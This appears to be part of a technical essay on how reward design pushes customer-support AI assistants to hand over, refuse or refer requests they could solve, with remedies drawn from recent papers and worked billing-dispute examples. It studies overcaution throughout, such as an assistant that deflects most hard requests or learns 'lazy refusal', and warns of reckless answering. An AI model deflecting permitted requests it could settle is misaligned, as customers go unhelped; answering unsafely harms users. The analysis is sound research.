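**Recorded success rises, but the whole-group success rate doesn't.** Recorded success can rise even if the only change is when a model answers. Choe and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same underlying model but different confidence thresholds. The stricter one answered a share of the images that was 20 percentage points smaller and scored 0.06 higher on those it answered, with no difference in ability.

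But the whole-group rate may stay flat because customers are bringing harder disputes or because the billing team is short of staff. The company can check by keeping a random few per cent of customers on the old version. Customers on both versions will then bring the same mix of disputes to the same billing team in the same month. If the new version has a higher recorded success rate but its customers are no better off, neither harder disputes nor a staff shortage explains the difference between the versions. If the new version were better at judging what to hand over, more of its customers should have been helped.

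If an assistant deflects hard requests much more often after training, it may be showing good judgement, since hard requests are often best handled by a specialist. To check, the developer can simulate the same billing dispute twice, once with a billing agent free in two minutes and once with the billing team closed until Monday. A model that considers the customer's alternatives should hand over less often when nobody is available. If the assistant hands over just as often, it has probably learned to respond to difficulty alone. The developer should measure difficulty with the earlier model or with expert ratings, because the new model's own attempts are no longer a fair sample.

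**The same model can solve many of the requests it deflects.** Che and colleagues saw an extreme case of this when they forced their small model to answer questions it had learned to refuse. A developer can run the same test on saved disputes, but should average the success rate over many tries. If the model succeeds once in eight tries, *q* is about 0.13, and handing the dispute over may well be right.

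A high success rate on deflected requests can also mean only that the model is good. In an invented example from Choe and colleagues, two classifiers each decline 40 cases out of 100 by the same rule. One would have got 80% of those cases right and the other 60%. They are equally good on easier cases. An older measure that gives credit for declining only when the hidden answer is wrong scores the weaker classifier higher, at 0.72 against 0.66. Similarly, the number of solvable deflections may rise after a model upgrade simply because the model can solve more. Deflections should be judged by whether *q* is higher than *v* for those requests.

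Even without missing outcomes, an assistant could show all three signs because human raters rewarded caution. Comparing routes is one way to tell these causes apart. Suppose the company adds the results of handoffs to the training data but can't find out what happens after the assistant refers customers to a shop. If missing outcomes are the cause, shop referrals should grow more than handoffs as training continues. If both grow at about the same rate, a general preference for caution is more likely. The company would also have to check that the shops hadn't become better at settling disputes in the meantime.

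## Changing what the assistant is scored on

Once the phone company has rough estimates of *q* and *v*, it knows which kinds of dispute its assistant should attempt. But training still pushes the assistant to attempt a dispute only when *q* exceeds *c*. The company therefore has to move *c* towards *v*, or keep outcome rewards from affecting the choice and use another method to decide which disputes the assistant attempts.

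### Scoring the final result

The company can score the assistant on how the customer's problem ended, regardless of who solved it, minus penalties for the cost and delay of human help. If a billing agent refunds the customer an hour after the handoff, the handoff scores 1 minus penalties for the agent's time and the hour's wait. If she gives up in the queue, it scores 0 minus the penalty for her wait. The average handoff score is then *v*, so the gap between *c* and *v* closes for every kind of request whose results the company can find.

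Clinical trials use the same principle. Researchers usually compare everyone they assigned to a drug with everyone they assigned to the alternative, including patients who stopped taking the drug. If they left those patients out, a drug with severe side effects could look good because the comparison would include only the people who tolerated it.

The rule has to cover the assistant's own attempts as well as handoffs. Suppose the assistant credits the customer for one month instead of three, and a billing agent fixes the mistake on day nine. The customer's problem was solved, so the attempt should earn 1, minus deductions for the agent's time and the nine days of delay. If the company scored that attempt as zero while giving handoffs credit for the agents' work, training would favour handing over.

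Researchers call the general problem *learning to defer*. According to a survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the best rule is to hand over a case when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. An uncertain model should therefore keep a case that the expert would handle no better.

In *TACIT-Switch*, Lei and Huang (2026) study handoffs in which a small, cheap model starts each task and a larger one can take over for the rest of it. They score the handoff rule by whether the task succeeds in the end, whichever model finishes it, under a limit on average cost. For training, they run each model on every task from start to finish to see whether the larger one can do it. If only the larger model succeeds, a "teacher" reads the small model's run and marks roughly when a handoff would have helped. The trained rule hands over the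 task as repeated actions, invalid actions and other signs of trouble build up, unless the larger model would probably fail too.

In a simulation, the small model alone completed 44.6% of tasks, while the larger one completed 84.9% but cost three times as much per step. The handoff rule reached 73.5%, compared with 62.4% to 66.1% for other ways of choosing between the models at nearly the same cost. The phone company can't copy the training method with live customers, because it can't have both the assistant and a billing agent settle the same dispute.

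The company can still score the result that did occur. For handoffs, it has to join the billing agent's record to the conversation. For refusals and referrals, it has to follow up with customers, but not all of them. If it follows up with a random tenth and gives each result ten times the weight in training, the average update is the same as if it had followed up with everyone. The updates will be noisier, though, and results will still be missing for customers who don't reply. Training also has to wait for the results.

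#### Charging for human help

As the 100-request example showed, skilled staff make even needless handoffs look good unless the score includes a penalty for using their time. But a fixed penalty can be wrong, because a handoff at a busy time makes other customers wait. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out the right penalty for a service whose experts have a queue. The system should hand over a case when the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the cost of the expert's time plus the loss from the extra waiting it causes.

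In a simple version, the experts finish one case per period with probability *μ*, and each waiting case costs *h* per period. Clearing a queue of *b* cases then costs *hb*(*b* + 1)/(2*μ*) on average. One more case adds *h*(*b* + 1)/*μ* if nobody else arrives, so the tenth case adds ten times as much waiting cost as the first. On MedMCQA's medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when the experts could finish every case before the next arrived, but it made a large difference when they were slower.

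Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right. A company would instead have to use its billing agents' real success rate and keep it up to date, because tired or overloaded agents may solve fewer disputes as well as take longer.

Scoring the final result also gives the assistant a reason to hand over well. If it passes on the cancellation date and the name of the shop, the agent can settle the dispute sooner and the handoff scores higher. Handing over early also helps because, according to the survey, deferral recovers less once mistakes have accumulated, such as when the assistant issues two wrong credits before it calls for help.

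### Putting a price on deflection

If the company can't recover individual results, it can choose *c* itself. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives a model a fixed reward whenever it abandons an answer and triggers a fallback, such as a refusal or a handoff. The paper describes this reward both as the value of the fallback and as a setting that controls how often the model abstains. But a company that uses it as the value of a handoff has to estimate it from what happens to customers, and can't just adjust it until the handoff rate looks right.

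A penalty on deflections also has no effect unless deflections are in the training data. If the software drops every handoff from that data, training never uses their scores, so lowering them changes nothing.

#### One price for every request

A common reward for question answering gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. This works like the confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each penalty sets only one threshold. With a penalty of one point, for example, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above one half, and this threshold is the same for every question.

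Users with different alternatives need different thresholds. Suppose the phone company's assistant can hand its 30 medium requests to billing agents, who solve 95% of them at a cost of 0.25 per case, so *v* is 0.70. It can refer the customers with the ten hard requests back to the shop, where 20% get their problem solved, so *v* is 0.20. The assistant would solve 60% of the medium requests and 30% of the hard ones, so it should hand over the medium requests and attempt the hard ones. But if every deflection is scored at 0.75, it deflects both.

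The company now subtracts a flat penalty from that score for each case that staff handle. The table assumes training runs to completion, and its last column uses a penalty of 0.25.

| Deflection score | Requests attempted | Users helped, out of 100 | Less the cost of staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 for all | Easy | 84.5 | 77 |
| 0.45 for all (penalty of 0.30) | Easy and medium | 74 | 74 |
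| 0.25 for all (penalty of 0.50) | All | 75 | 75 |
| 0.70 for handoffs, 0.20 for shop referrals | Easy and hard | 85.5 | 78 |

The smaller penalty stops the useful handoffs and leaves the harmful referrals in place. The larger one gets the assistant to attempt the hard requests, which helps one more customer, but 10.5 fewer customers with medium requests get their problem solved. No single score can work, because it would have to be above 0.60 for the medium requests and below 0.30 for the hard ones.

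#### A price that varies by request

One value of *v* per route is enough in this example, but in practice *v* also varies within a route. A handoff at noon on Tuesday is worth more than one after the billing team has gone home. The company could train a model on its follow-up results to predict *v* from the kind of dispute, the route and the length of the queue, and use the prediction as the deflection score. The prediction doesn't have to be exact. If the model predicted 0.28 for a shop referral instead of 0.20, the assistant would still learn to attempt the hard requests, because *q* is 0.30.

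Several published methods vary the reward for abstaining by request, but they base it on how well the model would do, not on how the user would fare if it abstained. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, then replaces the 0 with 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the share of the model's sampled attempts that are correct. Abstaining therefore earns 1 when none of the attempts are correct and −1 when all of them are.

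Although this reward varies a lot, the model should switch at the same point as under the flat reward. An attempt is worth 2*p* − 1 on average, which exceeds the variable reward of 1 − 2*p* only when *p* is above one half. The variable reward strengthens the incentive on very easy and very hard questions and may help a model learn faster, but it doesn't depend on whether a billing agent is available.

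The measured gains were also modest. The method beat the flat reward on 17 of 31 question sets when scored on a measure that balances missed abstentions against needless ones. Each result came from a single training run.

*To Answer or to Abstain* also adjusts for effort. Searching for an answer takes many steps while refusing takes one, which biases models towards what the paper calls "lazy refusal", so the paper lowers the reward for refusing. This helps with a real training problem, but the reward for refusing still depends only on the model.

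*Abstain-R1* (2026) penalises abstention only on questions that have an answer. Without the penalty, the model handled unanswerable questions best, but it refused many more answerable ones and its accuracy on them dropped sharply. A penalty of 1 gave higher accuracy and fewer false refusals than a penalty of 0.5, and the model still did well on unanswerable questions. This method requires each question to be labelled beforehand as answerable or unanswerable. A benchmark has such labels, but the phone company often can't tell in advance which disputes the assistant could settle.

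Stoianov and colleagues applied a penalty of this general kind to T-Tech's support agent. They gave an acceptable handoff less credit if one of the model's other sampled replies to the same customer was a text answer with a higher score. The handoff's score depended on the model's own replies, not on what happened to the customer afterwards.

#### Getting a model to follow the price

Details of the training method can distort the score set for abstaining or deflecting. When Pan and colleagues put their varying reward directly into GRPO, it changed the average and spread of scores for the whole group of replies. On hard questions this weakened the reinforcement of the rare correct answers, and average accuracy fell from 67.07% to 66.31%. They therefore calculated the scores for correct and wrong answers as before and adjusted only the score for abstaining. Che and colleagues found that dividing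 by the spread of scores could override the deflection score. T-Tech's developers left out this division.

A model that never tries a handoff can't learn from how handoffs are scored either. Jha and colleagues found that training on examples of abstention before reinforcement learning could help, if applied carefully.

Another option is to tell the model the penalties for errors and escalations. In *Act or Escalate?*, researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that use a stated accuracy to find the chance of an error, multiply it by the penalty for an error and compare the result with the penalty for escalating. The trained model chose correctly in 100% of cases, even on a dataset it had not seen in training. When the researchers removed the stated accuracy, the model made up figures and got about 84% right. A company could use this approach to change the penalty for a handoff as the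 queue grows, without retraining, but it would have to supply a good estimate of the accuracy, *q*.

### Comparing attempts only with attempts

A company without a trustworthy estimate of *v* can at least remove the push towards deflection by using the per-request baseline described earlier. This works because the baseline compares an attempt only with other attempts at the same request.

The missing outcomes then no longer affect how often the assistant hands over, but nothing else corrects that rate. An assistant that already deflects 91% of hard requests keeps deflecting them, and one that answers questions about chest pain when it should send people to hospital keeps answering them. The method also needs several scored attempts at each request, which a live service rarely has.

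The company could combine this baseline with a separate model that decides when to hand over, as Intercom does for Fin. It would train the answering model on outcome rewards and the handover model on the follow-up results. If the answering model can still deflect, the company should test it on a fixed set of disputes before and after each round of training, because training on other requests can change how often it hands over disputes.

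### Learning from the cases people take over

A better reward does little for disputes that the assistant has almost stopped attempting. In the earlier example, the assistant attempted only six of 10,000 hard requests after two rounds of training. If the company randomly selected 5% of the deflected requests for supervised attempts, with a billing agent checking each credit, it would get about 500 more results.

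These attempts don't move *c* towards *v*. They supply the missing results for *q* and give the assistant practice.

Using forced attempts in reinforcement learning takes care because the software, not the model, chose them. The usual correction reduces the weight of replies the model would rarely have produced. If the model attempts 0.06% of hard requests and the software forces 5% of the rest, each attempt gets about 1% of its normal weight. A developer may therefore prefer to use the successful attempts as examples for the model to imitate. Since imitating only successes encourages attempts however poor the odds, the developer should add these examples only where the measured *q* exceeds *v*.

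#### Using the expert's answer

Each handoff can also show whether the assistant would have been right. In the setting that Saketos and colleagues study, the model drafts an answer to every question, and when the system hands a question to an expert, it compares the draft with the expert's answer. If the system sends the draft to the user instead, it gets no information about whether the draft was correct. Evidence about the model's accuracy therefore comes only from handoffs, whereas in the usual support log it comes only from questions the assistant answered itself.

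The method starts by assuming the lowest accuracy that fits the evidence at each level of the model's confidence. It hands over more cases at first, then accepts more drafts as the experts' answers make its estimates more certain. If a system used the average accuracy instead, a lucky run of correct drafts at the start could end the reviews that would have revealed its error. For the phone company, this caution makes sense only if the company saves the assistant's drafts and compares them with what the billing agents do.

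Copying human agents' replies is less promising. Stoianov and colleagues could fully verify only 74.8% of the factual claims in T-Tech operators' replies from the records and documents available to their AI agent. About half of the unresolved claims concerned missing or incomplete customer records. A model trained on replies rewritten to remove unsupported claims met the customer's need in 55.2% of cases, compared with 80.4% for the model trained on filtered GPT-5.5 conversations. The unresolved claims were more useful for identifying missing documents and tools. If the billing agent settled a dispute by looking at the shop's records, the company can give the assistant access to them or accept that such disputes should go to a person.

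Intercom says it doesn't train on conversations between its clients' staff and customers. A supplier with that policy would need its clients' permission for any of this.

#### Where a bad attempt does harm

A supervised attempt exposes one customer to delay and some risk so that later customers get a better assistant. That may be acceptable for a small credit, which the company can reverse. But a person with crushing chest pain may lose time they can't get back, even if a doctor later corrects the assistant's advice.

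Medical researchers normally assign patients to treatments at random only when they are unsure which treatment is better. Under the same standard, the assistant could attempt randomly chosen disputes where *q* and *v* seem close, but not those where a specialist is clearly safer. The customer should also know that she is dealing with an assistant and be able to reach a person.

Supervision protects the user only if the reviewer has time to check. A reviewer who approves 200 proposed credits an hour may miss the same wrong date that the assistant missed. For dangerous requests, the company can score the assistant on simulated cases or unsent drafts, and keep a fixed rule that sends the user to expert help. The assistant may then remain worse at those requests than it could have been.

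### Grading what the reply contains

Developers can also score a deflection by its content. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with the training method it introduced for GPT-5. Earlier training had taught its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to want. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a reward that depends on the reply instead.

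One grader scores the reply's safety and another scores its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and training uses the two scores multiplied together. A reply can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives.

Suppose someone asks how car thieves work. Under OpenAI's policy, the model may give a broad overview but not detailed instructions. If the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, hypothetical scores of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety would give the instructions a reward of 0.18. An overview with 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety would get 0.6, and a bare refusal with 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety would get 0.1.

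OpenAI compared this method with refusal training using two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. It also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, but those models differ in many other ways. In each comparison, three to five people reviewed the replies to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts on illicit behaviour.

| Comparison | Training | Judged safe | Judged more helpful than the other |
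| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe-completion | 90% | 56% |

In the controlled comparison, the share of clearly unsafe replies also fell by a third. Automated grading on about 9,000 prompts gave broadly similar results, apart from a small drop in safety on malicious requests about illicit acts. These results are good evidence that a model can refuse less bluntly without becoming less safe.

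Safe-completion training gives deflections an explicit score and distinguishes a bare refusal from a useful referral, so a blank database field no longer sets *c*. But the graders see only the prompt and the reply, so they score how helpful a referral looks, and the difference between apparent and real *v* remains. For example, a referral to a helpline that closed last year may score as well as one to a helpline that answers.

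Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, try to make a small model better at recognising harmless requests that look dangerous. The model reasons in text before it answers. On harmful prompts, they reward the reasoning for exploring a harmful response, up to a cap, and the final answer for being safe. On harmless prompts, they reward helpfulness. The idea is that a model that can consider a dangerous reading of a request without acting on it has less need to refuse at the first sign of danger.

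When the researchers added the two rewards for harmful prompts and applied the total to the whole reply, the reasoning grew steadily more harmful and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. Scoring the reasoning and the answer separately solved this.

They combined two rates into one measure, the share of attacks the model resisted and the share of suspicious-looking but harmless prompts it didn't refuse. The separately scored model reached 0.930, compared with 0.910 for the added rewards and 0.892 for a reward based on the final answer alone. They averaged the weights of four training runs for each method, so luck in a single run is a less likely explanation, though the gains are modest.

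Kim and Kumar address refusals that come from poor judgement about a request. Their test counts any reply that isn't a refusal as compliance, even if the answer is wrong, and nobody follows up with the user. It therefore doesn't measure how well an attempt turned out or what the user could have done instead. Separating rewards as they do may still be useful for support assistants, where a developer could score the decision to hand over by the final result and score the wording of the reply for quality.

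### The worry about reckless assistants

Pressure against deflection can make assistants answer things they shouldn't. When Stoianov and colleagues rewarded T-Tech's agent only for covering the facts in the operator's reply, with no penalty for unsupported additions, the automatic judge flagged 76.7% of its text answers.

Their final reward did penalise unsupported claims, and the agent trained with it answered far more of the benchmark conversations in text than the filtered imitator did. Experts who reviewed live conversations still found critical errors in only 0.9% of the final agent's, compared with 3.1% of the imitator's. An agent can therefore deflect less and still make fewer serious errors if the reward penalises those errors. But T-Tech's agent could only look things up, so its mistakes could do less damage than a wrong refund.

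The remedies in this section are meant to make *c* equal *v*, which sometimes requires more deflection. In the example with billing agents and shop referrals, an assistant that attempted all 100 requests should learn to hand over 30 of them.

The company also has to count the harm from bad attempts. Suppose the assistant gets nine in ten requests right, but each wrong answer does enough harm to score −4. Then *q* is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the assistant should hand these requests to an expert whose help is worth 0.70.

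The objection is strongest where that harm doesn't reach the records. A person who follows bad medical advice may never return to the chat, and a service that treats silence as success would score the attempt at 1. Lowering *c* to the true *v* would then make the assistant attempt too much, because its training overstates *q*. Where bad attempts can do serious harm, the developer needs to follow up on attempts as carefully as on deflections before pushing the assistant to deflect less.
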